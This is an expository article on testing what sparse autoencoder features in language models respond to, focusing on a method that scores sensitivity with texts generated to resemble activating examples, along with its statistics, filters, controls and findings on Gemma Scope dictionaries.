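# Testing what a neural network feature responds to without describing it in words

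## Features, activating examples and the question a test must answer

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a quantity inside a network that is positive on some inputs and zero on the rest. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. A feature corresponds to one direction in the space of those vectors, so a researcher can compute its value at every token of any text. One feature might be high where a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and zero nearly everywhere else. Some authors call a feature a "latent".

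Researchers look for features because a network's neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more things than it has neurons, using a different combination of neurons for each. If that is right, better units than neurons exist, but researchers have to extract them.

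A network learns its features during training, so an extracted feature comes without a label, and researchers have to find out empirically what it responds to. They usually look at texts on which the feature is active, write a short description of what the texts have in common, and score the description. But a feature can also be tested without a description. For example, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) have a language model write new texts that resemble the ones activating a feature, and count how often the feature is active on them.

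### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

The features in question mostly come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite another network's activation vectors as sums of a few features. It has two parts. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per feature,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those numbers,

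$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$. With directions of length one, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction and the sum penalises activity, so the SAE learns to get by with few active features per token. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser activity and worse reconstruction.

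The number of features in the dictionary is the SAE's width. The average number of features active on a token is its L0, so a higher L0 means a less sparse SAE. The width can be much larger than the L0. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, all with an L0 below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features left up to 35% unexplained.

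The person training the SAE chooses L0, directly or through $\lambda$, and may choose the wrong value. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) estimates that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, is around 200 to 250, while most of the openly available SAEs it surveys have an L0 below 100. So when a feature behaves oddly in a test, the cause may be the SAE's settings rather than the language model.

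What counts as "active" also depends on the kind of SAE. With a plain ReLU, any positive value counts. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024) use a variant called JumpReLU, which has a separate learned threshold for each feature and sets everything below it to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so tests of those features also depend on learned thresholds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, describe TopK SAEs as keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token and then zeroing any of those whose score is not positive. A TopK feature can therefore switch off because other features scored higher, even if its own score hasn't changed. This matters because the tests mostly count when a feature is on.

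### Activating examples

To see what a feature responds to, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of ordinary text, records where the feature is active, and keeps some of those passages as the feature's activating examples. The simplest selection rule is to keep the passages with the highest activation. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule MaxAct. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate their features with passages from the top 20.

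Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens in sequences of 128 and cut out each activating token with ten tokens on either side. They keep 15 passages per feature: the ten strongest, plus five sampled with a preference for higher activation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of selecting examples. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples were concise and fitted those examples, but failed to capture the other passages on which the feature was active. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activation strengths could lead to descriptions too broad to mean much.

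Some features yield few activating examples or none. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of the public corpus RedPajama-v2 through an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of the features never activated. On a different corpus, closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated, so a feature that looks dead on one corpus may activate on another.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

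Suppose a researcher has 10,000 passages, of which 100 contain some concept, and a feature whose activating examples seem to be about that concept. The feature is active on 40 of the 100 passages that contain the concept and on 10 of the other 9,900.

| | Feature active | Feature off | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concept present | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

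Three different shares come out of this table:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of relevant passages on which the feature is active: 40/100 = 0.40.
- **Specificity** is the share of irrelevant passages on which it stays off: 9,890/9,900, or about 0.999.
- **Precision** is the share of the passages activating the feature that are relevant: 40/50 = 0.80.

Specificity is the least informative of these for a rare concept. A feature that never came on would score a perfect 1. If the feature in the table were active on 110 irrelevant passages instead of 10, its specificity would still be about 0.989, but its precision would fall to 40/150, or 0.27. (There is a trap in the terminology here. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, define "specificity" as the probability that the concept is present given that the feature is active,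 which is precision in the sense used above. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues use the word in the same way.)

Someone who looks only at activating examples sees only the left-hand column, the 50 passages where the feature is active. About four-fifths of a random sample of these would be relevant. The strongest 20 could easily all be relevant, because precision tends to rise with activation strength. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The second percentage rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at high activation.

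The 60 missed passages cannot appear in the list, however long it is. Another feature might be active on all 100 relevant passages and on 25 irrelevant ones. Its precision would also be 0.80 (100/125), and its top examples might look just as coherent. A researcher could not tell from the list of examples that this feature catches every relevant passage while the first misses 60 of them.

Templeton and colleagues found something similar with features they had chosen to demonstrate their method. They had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate about a thousand activations of each of four features, and the strong activations all closely matched the proposed description. They reported more trouble with sensitivity, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave the Golden Gate Bridge feature the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia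 article in several languages, and the feature was strongly active each time. That is encouraging, but the first sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is a very easy test.

Turner and colleagues then looked for harder cases by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of the four concepts. They found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features were mostly inactive where their concept was present, even in snippets with very high ratings. For example, the "brain sciences" feature was inactive on every token of a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated 10 out of 10 for relevance to neuroscience.

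### What a missed text costs

Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature whose activating examples are all harmful requests. If the feature is active on every harmful request, tracing its role can reveal how the model processes harmful requests in general. If it is active on only some of them, tracing its role mainly reveals how the model processes those particular requests.

The harm is more direct when someone uses the feature as an alarm. Bricken and colleagues propose this use, monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature. With the table's numbers, the alarm goes off for 40 of 100 harmful requests. An operator who reviews the alarms finds that four in five are genuine, so the detector seems decent, but the review doesn't reveal the 60 harmful requests that the alarm missed.

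The model may still have represented those 60 as harmful. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that an SAE can split a concept across several features or represent it with a more specialised one, so an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent. For example, the Arabic feature was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different Arabic feature was active on those instances. Low sensitivity is a property of a single feature, but it still matters to anyone who relies on that feature alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a description supported only by selected activating examples as weak evidence.

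### Two meanings of "without labels"

The worked table depends on knowing which 100 passages contain the concept. Real features come with no such list, and the tests differ mainly in where they get it. The phrase "without labels" is confusing here because "label" can mean either a written description of the feature, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", or a concept annotation, which is a mark on each text recording whether a named concept is present. A test may need one kind of label but not the other.

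Tests that score a description need no concept annotations, because they check the description against the feature's recorded activity. Evaluation on labelled examples needs no description. It checks how well a feature picks out texts already marked for concepts on a fixed list. The filtering by Turner and colleagues used both a description and annotations, since Claude needed a written concept before it could rate the snippets. Three kinds of test need neither. One uses newly written texts that resemble the activating examples, and another uses paraphrases of a text on which the feature was active. The third is intruder detection, in which a judge sees several activating examples and one non-activating example and has to pick out the non-activating one.

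Dropping the description removes an ambiguity. If a feature stays off on a text that fits its description, either the feature has missed a relevant text or the description was wrong. Templeton and colleagues had already suspected that many features represent something more specific than people can make out from the examples. The brain sciences feature, for instance, may respond to something narrower than neuroscience in general. But dropping the description also changes what "relevant" means. For Turner and colleagues, a relevant text contains the concept. For Tian and colleagues, it resembles the activating examples, and for Huang and colleagues, it paraphrases a text on which the feature was active. All three groups report a "sensitivity", but with different denominators, so a 0.9 from one test and a 0.6 from another can both be correct.

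Tests that use a description produce an auto-interpretability score, and three versions are common. In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 0 at chance. In detection, the model reads the description and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, the model reads the description and passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 at chance.

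In this version of detection, the judge has to tell the feature's top activating passages from other passages chosen at random. In the worked table, that comparison would barely test for the feature's main fault, which is that it misses 60 of every 100 passages containing the concept. Only 60 of the 9,950 passages where the feature is off contain the concept, about 0.6%, so a random draw of 50 would include any of them less than a third of the time. A description that named only the concept could therefore get a nearly perfect score.

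## Writing new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples

Tian and colleagues have a language model write ten texts for each feature instead of searching a corpus for relevant ones, as Turner and colleagues had to. The feature should be active on all ten, so the score is the number of texts that activate it.

### From fifteen examples to ten new texts

The method starts with 15 of the feature's activating examples, the ten strongest and five weaker ones. This selection follows *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmark tests for SAEs, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it in detail. The procedure first takes the ten strongest activations that don't overlap. It then discards everything as strong as those and samples the five weaker examples from what remains, with probability proportional to activation.

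This lets in a few weaker activations. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, at a strength of about 8 on 100 of them and about 1 on the other 900. The ten strongest are always included. Among the remaining tokens, the 90 strong ones have a total weight of 720 and the 900 weak ones have a total weight of 900, so on average 2.8 of the five extra examples are weak. Weak activations therefore make up just under a fifth of the feature's examples, though they account for 90% of the tokens on which it is active.

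All 15 examples go to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a single query, with double curly braces around the tokens on which the feature is active. The prompt describes the task as writing more text that strongly activates the same feature, and explains that features respond word by word and that the response to a word can't depend on anything after it. The new texts should keep whatever all the examples share and vary only in the ways the examples do, to about the same degree and without near-repeats. If the examples share a topic but differ in tone, for instance, the new texts should keep the topic and vary the tone. The prompt also explains that the common element could be something other than a topic, such as a grammatical structure, a particular name, or a bit of formatting like a comma or a line break.

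Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the word "resource" in writing about software. Its activating examples include a line of C++ code, a question about the Java equivalent of JavaScript's resource folder, and a remark that some check isn't very resource-intensive. The new texts include a C++ function for freeing resource memory, a question about setting up the resource directory in a Python web application, and a warning against heavy computation during resource allocation. The word and the software setting stay the same, and the kind of text varies much as it did in the activating examples.

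The prompt requests 11 texts, and Tian and colleagues score ten. They run each one through the language model and the SAE and record whether the feature is active. If $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the new texts for feature $i$, and $A_i(t)$ is 1 when the feature is active on text $t$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} A_i(t_j).$$

Say the "resource" feature is active on eight of its ten texts and stays off on the question about the web application and on the warning. Its score is then 8/10, or 0.8. This is an estimate of

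$$S_i = P\big(A_i(t)=1\big), \qquad t \sim G(E_i),$$

where $E_i$ is the set of 15 examples and $G(E_i)$ is the distribution of texts that the generating model writes when it sees them. So the true sensitivity $S_i$ is not a property of the feature alone. With a different generating model, or another 15 examples, there would be a different $S_i$ to estimate.

The count also ignores how strongly the feature responds, which Tian and colleagues list as a limitation. The choice of cut-off can matter a good deal. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of generator, a language model trained to write text that activates a given direction inside Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. It wrote eight texts for each of 1,998 SAE features. For 11.6% of the features, none of the eight texts passed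 the SAE's own activation threshold. That share rose to 24.6% when a text had to reach at least half of the feature's peak activation in the corpus.

### Leaving out the description

If a language model is asked for texts that fit a description of the feature, which is the more obvious method, a failure could again be due to the description. Suppose someone describes the "resource" feature as responding to "the management of resources in software". The model could reasonably write a passage about freeing memory that never uses the word "resource". The feature might well stay off, and its score would fall even though it had missed nothing. A model given the examples themselves can also use the fact that the word appears in every one.

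When Tian and colleagues added descriptions to the prompt in preliminary experiments, the activation rate fell. The descriptions probably drew the generating model's output away from details in the examples, but the lower rate doesn't establish this. They might also have led to more varied texts, which would make the test harder and arguably better.

Even without a description, the generating model still has to infer what the examples have in common. If it infers the wrong pattern, the new texts won't contain what the feature responds to, and the score will fall even though the feature is right to stay inactive. The method therefore removes one source of ambiguity, the written description, but keeps another, the model's inference. Errors in that inference are harder to inspect because researchers have no description to read and dispute.

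This problem seems to affect some kinds of feature much more than others. As a comparison for their own method, De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran one close to that of Tian and colleagues. They showed a language model 16 corpus passages for each feature, with no description, and had it write eight new texts. All eight texts failed for 0.2% of features about a topic, 2.2% of features about a particular word, 10.5% of features that respond to a repetition of earlier text, and 11.9% of features tied to a template. The last two kinds depend on how a passage is laid out, often over some distance, and a writer who gets the subject matter right can easily get the layout wrong. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against these features than against topic features.

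### Which features get a score

Tian and colleagues don't score every feature. The first filter requires at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. Chance affects which features near this cutoff pass. If activations are scattered at random, a feature that is active on average once in 100,000 tokens passes about 90% of the time, and one that is active once in 200,000 tokens passes about 8% of the time. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that removing rare features biases their results towards common ones.

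The bias probably makes features look better than they are. In the comparison by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, at least one of the eight texts activated the feature for 84.5% of features in the rarest quarter, and for between 97.6% and 100% in the other three quarters.

The second filter removes features that need more context than their saved examples contain. A feature's value at a token can depend on every earlier token in the sequence. There may be a hundred earlier tokens during the corpus search, but a saved example keeps only ten. If the feature relied on something further back, it may no longer be active on its own shortened example. A new text of similar length would then fail to activate it for lack of context, whatever the text was about. Tian and colleagues ran into this problem with example texts distributed with SAEBench. They therefore run the shortened examples through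 the model again and drop any feature that is active on fewer than 90% of them. With 15 examples, a feature can be inactive on one but not on two.

This filter removes features that need a longer context. It excluded an average of 35.6% of features across 112 SAEs from the SAEBench collection. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, it excluded 51.0% of features at a width of about 65,000 and 78.8% at about 1 million. An average score for the widest of these SAEs therefore covers roughly a fifth of the features that went into the evaluation. Tian and colleagues got the same main results with other cut-offs.

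There is a reasonable worry that the filter also removes features that are simply unreliable. If a feature is only just above its threshold on its own examples, a small change can switch it off, whether the change is a shorter context or a new wording. Discarding such features would raise the average score. For the SAEBench collection, Tian and colleagues report that average sensitivity was 0.830 before the filter and 0.983 after it. (The second figure is a little odd. The filtered averages lie between 0.978 and 0.987 for every group of SAEs, which is also about what one would get by averaging the activation rate on the shortened examples over features that had to reach 90% on it. It would be unwise to lean on the exact size of the increase.)

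### Checking the texts by eye

When a feature stays off on a new text, that is evidence against the feature only if the text resembles the activating examples. Tian and colleagues checked this resemblance with 102 human judgements. The texts included 62 generated texts on which the feature had stayed off, and the rest came from two control groups, one of which consisted of genuine activating examples. Annotators from the paper's own author team compared each text with a feature's activating examples without knowing which group the text belonged to. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones.

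The annotators also rejected 17% of the passages that had actually activated the feature. Their strictness may therefore explain much of the fifth of apparent misses that would seem, from the 79% alone, to be the generating model's fault.

The samples are small, with 62 texts in one group and fewer than 40 in the other, so the 95% margin of error on the four-point difference is at least 15 points either way. The generated texts could be as good as the real examples or noticeably worse. Blinding kept the annotators from favouring one group, but they had designed the method and may have had a particular idea of what counts as similar, so outside annotators would have made the check stronger.

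Even the pessimistic reading wouldn't change an individual score much. A feature that is active on six of its ten texts scores 0.60. If 21% of the four misses are bad texts, or about 0.8 of a text, the corrected score is 6/9.2, or 0.65. If only the four-point excess over genuine examples is due to bad texts, the score rises by less than 0.01.

A harder problem is that people judge similarity by what they notice. Two passages can look interchangeable to a reader and still differ in something that affects the network, such as how a word splits into tokens. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that some rare features may encode details of wording or syntax that a paraphrase changes. Such a feature would correctly stay inactive on the paraphrase but get a low score as a result. That score would mislead someone who wants to know what the feature computes, but someone who plans to use the feature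 as a stand-in for a concept that people recognise would correctly learn from it that the feature is unsuitable.

Bad texts can also raise the score. If the generating model merely copied its examples with a word or two changed, almost any feature would pass, and the test would add nothing to the examples themselves. The novelty and diversity of the texts therefore matter, and Tian and colleagues analysed both. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured diversity in their own version of the test with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. For eight texts, it is 1 if they all mean the same and 8 if they have nothing in common. Texts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote from corpus passages scored 3.4, and the eight strongest corpus passages scored 2.9. With a different model for comparing meanings, the figures were 5.7 and 4.5. The new texts were therefore somewhat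 more varied than the corpus passages, which rules out eight versions of the same text but not one close copy of each of eight passages.

### Words that come too early

A more mundane fault is that some generated texts put the target, the word meant to activate the feature, too early. The generating model marks this word with curly braces, so Tian and colleagues could check its position in each text. The target was the first token in 1.5% of the texts and had five or fewer tokens before it in about 30%, whereas the corpus examples have ten tokens before it. In the C++ function for the "resource" feature, for example, only "void free" comes before the target.

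A feature can use only the text before a word, so a target near the start of a text leaves it little context. The text might contain exactly the right words, but any that come after the target have no effect. Tian and colleagues found that most texts with early targets still activated their features, but failures were more common when less text came before the target. They conclude that this is a slight limitation that better prompting could reduce.

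That seems fair for the overall average, but it is less reassuring for individual features, because the generating model may open all ten texts for a feature in the same way. Tian and colleagues examined eight features that scored 0 even though language models could predict their activity well from a description. They think the low scores of three of these features may be due to texts that began with the target. Researchers should therefore check where the targets are before concluding anything about a feature that scored 0.

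### How much ten texts can tell

Ten is a small sample. If the texts are independent draws, the number that activate a feature with true sensitivity $S$ follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/10}$. For $S = 0.8$ this is 0.13. The chance that such a feature scores 0.5 or less is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.033,$$

or about 3%. The same calculation for other values gives:

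| True sensitivity | Chance of scoring 0.5 or less | Chance of scoring 0.9 or more |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 74% |

If a feature is active on eight of ten texts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity is 0.44 to 0.97. A feature that is active on all ten could still have a true sensitivity of 0.7.

A 3% chance matters when someone tests a thousand features and picks out the worst. If all thousand had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 33 would score 0.5 or less by bad luck alone, and a researcher looking for insensitive features might report them. The remedy is to generate new texts for the features that stand out and score them again. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for a score of 0, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fail on ten independent texts about once in ten million tries.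 Chance also has little effect on averages over many features. For 485 features, the number left per SAE at the largest Gemma Scope width, it produces an error of only about 0.005 in the mean.

All of this assumes independence, and there is good reason to doubt it. The ten texts come from one query, so the generating model has already produced the first nine when it writes the tenth, and all ten rest on the same reading of the examples. If that reading is slightly off, the texts will tend to fail together. Suppose that the outcomes of any two texts from the same query have a correlation of 0.2. (This number is only for illustration.) Ten texts then carry about as much information as

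$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.2} \approx 3.6$$

independent ones, and the standard error at $S = 0.8$ grows from 0.13 to 0.21. In a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes, the beta-binomial, the chance of scoring 0.5 or less goes up from 3% to about 14%.

In De Schamphelaere and colleagues' results, failures were concentrated in certain features. A single text written from the 16 corpus passages activated its feature 83.1% of the time. If every feature had a sensitivity of 0.831 and the texts were independent, all eight texts would fail for fewer than one feature in a million, but all eight failed for 4.7% of the 492 features. Features may differ in sensitivity, which is what the method is meant to measure, or the texts for a feature may share a mistake. Either would produce this pattern, so these figures can't show which explanation is right.

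Generating the texts for a feature in separate queries could help show whether failures come from the generating model's reading of the examples or from the feature itself. Suppose the model writes two texts in each of five queries. If both texts from a query succeed or fail together, the model's reading is the likely cause. If the failures are spread evenly over the queries, the feature is a more plausible cause. The examples would have to be sent five times instead of once.

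### Features that are active on everything

The method of Tian and colleagues uses only texts that are supposed to activate the feature, so a feature that is active on every text scores a perfect 1. The method fills in only the top row of the worked table in the previous section.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several such features that are active on more than 90% of all tokens. A feature can be much less active and still get a misleadingly high score, because one active token is enough for a text to count. If a feature were active on a random 10% of tokens, it would be active somewhere in 89% of 21-token texts, whatever they were about. At 1% of tokens, the figure would be 19%. Real activations tend to cluster, so the true baseline would be lower than these figures, but clearly above zero.

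Language models usually receive a special marker before the first word of a text, and some features respond to it. The coffee feature in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* was about as active on this marker as on texts about coffee. A tester who counted the marker would find the feature active on every text. The SAEBench procedure leaves such positions out.

The score $\hat{S}_i$ needs a control, $\hat{F}_i$, which is the share of unrelated texts on which the same feature is active. The difference $\hat{S}_i - \hat{F}_i$ is close to 1 for a feature that responds to the texts written to resemble its examples and to little else, and 0 for one that responds to all texts equally. A score of 0.9 with a control rate of 0.89 is little evidence that the feature is selective, while a score of 0.8 with a control rate of 0.01 is good evidence.

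Texts written for other features can serve as the control, which takes almost no extra work. A researcher who has tested 1,000 features with ten new texts each has 9,990 control texts for any given feature, and one run of the language model and the SAE over each text gives the values of all the features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared each feature's response to the texts their trained generator wrote for it with its response to 15,992 texts written for other features. They found that 91.3% of features responded more strongly to their own texts, by a median factor of 5.3. Random corpus passages would also work as controls. *SAEBench* already draws ten of them per feature to test descriptions, but ten is too few here, because a feature that is active on one unrelated text in 20 would be inactive on all ten about 60% of the time.

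Unrelated texts are a weak control. A feature that was active on every mention of any bridge would look like a Golden Gate Bridge feature if the control texts were about cookery and tax law. A tester would need texts about other bridges to tell the difference.

### What the texts are matched to

The new texts resemble the 15 examples, most of which activate the feature strongly. This matters when a feature's weaker activations are on different kinds of text, as in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One feature in that study activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker activations seem to relate to international conflict more broadly. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to the word "shuttle" in contexts unrelated to space.

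Suppose the nuclear weapons feature is active on every text about nuclear weapons and on 30% of texts about other conflicts. If eight of the ten new texts are about nuclear weapons and two are about other conflicts, its expected sensitivity score is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$. With five of each, it is 0.65. Both scores are correct for their mixture of texts, but the mixture depends mostly on which passages happened to be among the 15. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports the same problem with written descriptions, where the concept described largely depends on which kind of activation appears among the top examples. Removing the description doesn't remove this problem, because the generating model works from the same sort of examples.

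De Schamphelaere and colleagues give some evidence of how much the strongest examples leave out. They had a language model write a description from the 16 corpus passages that activated each feature most strongly, then use the description to recognise other passages on which the feature was active. The model recognised 71% of these passages overall and 37% of those with the weakest activations.

They also measured how closely new texts resemble the passages ranked 9th to 32nd by how strongly they activate a feature. Texts by Claude Opus 5 came about as close to these as the eight strongest corpus passages did (0.140 against 0.143 on one scale, and 0.255 against 0.287 on another). So the new texts seem to lose little of the examples' range. But passages ranked 9th to 32nd are still among a feature's strongest, so the comparison doesn't show how well the texts represent the thousands of weaker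 ones.

One could also try to generate texts without examples. The trained generator of De Schamphelaere and colleagues receives only the feature's direction, and a single one of its texts activates the feature 83.3% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a text written from corpus passages. But training rewarded the generator for text that produces activations along the given direction, so its success rate reflects whether it can find some text that works. GPT-4.1-mini's failures are informative because it gets no feedback about which of its texts activate the feature. The trained generator's texts are also less varied, with a Vendi score of 2.2 for eight texts, so they would probably cover even less of what a feature responds to.

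A more serious problem is that every example is chosen from texts on which the feature was active. Suppose a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active whenever a text uses the bridge's name and never when a text refers to it indirectly, as "the big red bridge in San Francisco". All 15 examples will then contain the name. The prompt instructs the generating model to keep whatever all the examples share and not to introduce new kinds of variation, so a model that follows its instructions will put the name in all ten new texts. The feature will score 1 even though it misses indirect references, because none of the new texts test them.

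This partly explains why Tian and colleagues report average scores of 0.85 to 0.94 for the Gemma Scope SAEs, while Turner and colleagues found features that were mostly inactive where their concept was present. (They also tested different models and SAEs, so the comparison is loose.) If the activating examples of the brain sciences feature never mention cell biology, a model that follows them closely is unlikely to write a passage like the one about axon growth. Once the context, the target positions and sampling error have been ruled out as causes, a low score is fairly serious, because the feature has failed on texts very similar to ones that activate it. A high score is evidence only about how the feature responds to texts similar to the examples.

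## What generated texts revealed about features and larger dictionaries

Tian and colleagues used their method to test whether features that look interpretable are also sensitive, and whether sensitivity changes with dictionary size. To study individual features, they sampled 10,000 from a Gemma Scope SAE that has a width of about 1 million and reconstructs activations of Gemma-2-2b. After filtering, 2,061 remained.

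### How many interpretable features have low sensitivity

Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 had an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning a language model could predict their activity well from a description. Among these, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had one of 0.2 or less.

Tian and colleagues conclude that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". This is fair as a claim about the number of such features but exaggerates their share, since about 94% of the interpretable features were active on more than half of their texts. If 82 in 10,000 sampled features have this problem, a dictionary of a million contains more than 8,000 of them, not counting any among the features that the filters removed.

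About 6% of interpretable features miss at least half their texts, which can matter to someone who uses several features at once. A researcher who picks 20 interpretable features at random has a chance of $1 - 0.939^{20}$, or about 72%, of including at least one of these.

Some of the 82 may be there by chance, since each score is based on only ten texts. Suppose all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.87, the top of the range Tian and colleagues report for dictionaries this wide. The table compares the observed numbers with what chance alone would then produce. The last column uses the beta-binomial model, with the same illustrative correlation of 0.2 as before, to allow for texts that fail together because the generating model misread the examples.

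| Sensitivity score | Features observed | Expected if texts are independent | Expected with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 7 | 97 |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | less than 0.01 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | less than 0.01 | 0.9 |

Chance explains almost none of the low scores if the texts are independent, but it could explain all 82 if they are modestly correlated, even if all features were equally sensitive. The human ratings are some evidence against this explanation, since the annotators found most of the failed texts hard to tell from real examples. Still, the moderately low scores are weaker evidence of real differences in sensitivity than they appear, and the very low scores are the strongest.

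### What sensitivity correlates with

Across the 2,061 features, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the auto-interpretability score, so each score accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that sensitivity measures a new aspect of feature quality.

The two measures probably do differ, but the correlation makes them look more independent than they are. Both scores are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. If half the variance in each were noise, a true correlation of 0.48 would show up as 0.24. About two-thirds of the features also scored 0.9 or more on auto-interpretability, which leaves little variation for sensitivity to correlate with. The test design is a better reason to think the measures differ, because an auto-interpretability test that compares top activating passages with random ones hardly ever includes a relevant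 text that the feature missed.

The correlation between sensitivity and frequency, meaning how often a feature is active, was −0.06, so rarer features showed no sign of being less sensitive. However, the filters had already removed the rarest features, which were the ones where De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that generated texts failed most often. The result of Tian and colleagues therefore probably holds only among fairly common features.

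They also checked decoder similarity, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the directions of other features in the dictionary. If near-duplicates were activating in place of a feature on some texts, features with close neighbours should have lower sensitivity. That would produce a negative correlation between similarity and sensitivity, but the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. This doesn't rule out feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some texts, because similarity between directions is only a crude sign of absorption.

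### Interpretable features that scored zero

Eight interpretable features scored 0. Each was active on at least 14 of its 15 shortened examples, as the filter required, yet on none of the ten texts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to resemble those examples.

Three of them are the features whose low scores may be due to texts that began with the target. Without those three, five features remain, or 0.4% of the 1,347. The correlated model predicts about one.

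One possible explanation is that the five features each respond to a fixed piece of text, such as a licence notice that appears on thousands of web pages. A language model could easily describe such a feature and recognise its passages, so the auto-interpretability score would be high. But a model told to write new texts would reword the notice, and the feature would not activate. This is a guess, but it fits the finding by De Schamphelaere and colleagues that generated texts fail much more often for features tied to a template than for features about a topic.

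If the guess is right, whether these features count as insensitive depends on the purpose. They would perform their narrow function well, but would be useless to anyone who read the description "licence notices" and expected the feature to be active on a new licence notice.

### Sensitive features that descriptions fail to predict

Features can also have high sensitivity but a low auto-interpretability score. Tian and colleagues looked at eight features drawn at random from those with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and an auto-interpretability score of 0.6 or less, and most seemed interpretable to them. The fault in such cases probably lies with the written description or the judge that used it, so a researcher who kept only features with high auto-interpretability scores would throw away good ones.

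The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of the authors' impressions of eight features. A feature that was active on all sorts of text would get the same pair of scores, because it would have high sensitivity and be hard to predict from any description. Very frequent features of this kind can't explain the overall results, because sensitivity doesn't rise with frequency. For a single feature, though, the only way to distinguish the two cases would be to measure how often it activates on unrelated texts.

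### Wider dictionaries have less sensitive features

Tian and colleagues compared dictionaries by scoring 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from about 65,000 to 1 million and L0s from 20 to 200. All the SAEs use JumpReLU and reconstruct layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The researchers started with 2,500 features from each SAE.

Average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 across the five SAEs with a width of 65,000 and from 0.85 to 0.87 across the six with a width of 1 million. The average feature therefore missed 6–8% of its texts in the narrowest dictionaries and 13–15% in the widest, about twice as many. The two sensitivity ranges are far from overlapping, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

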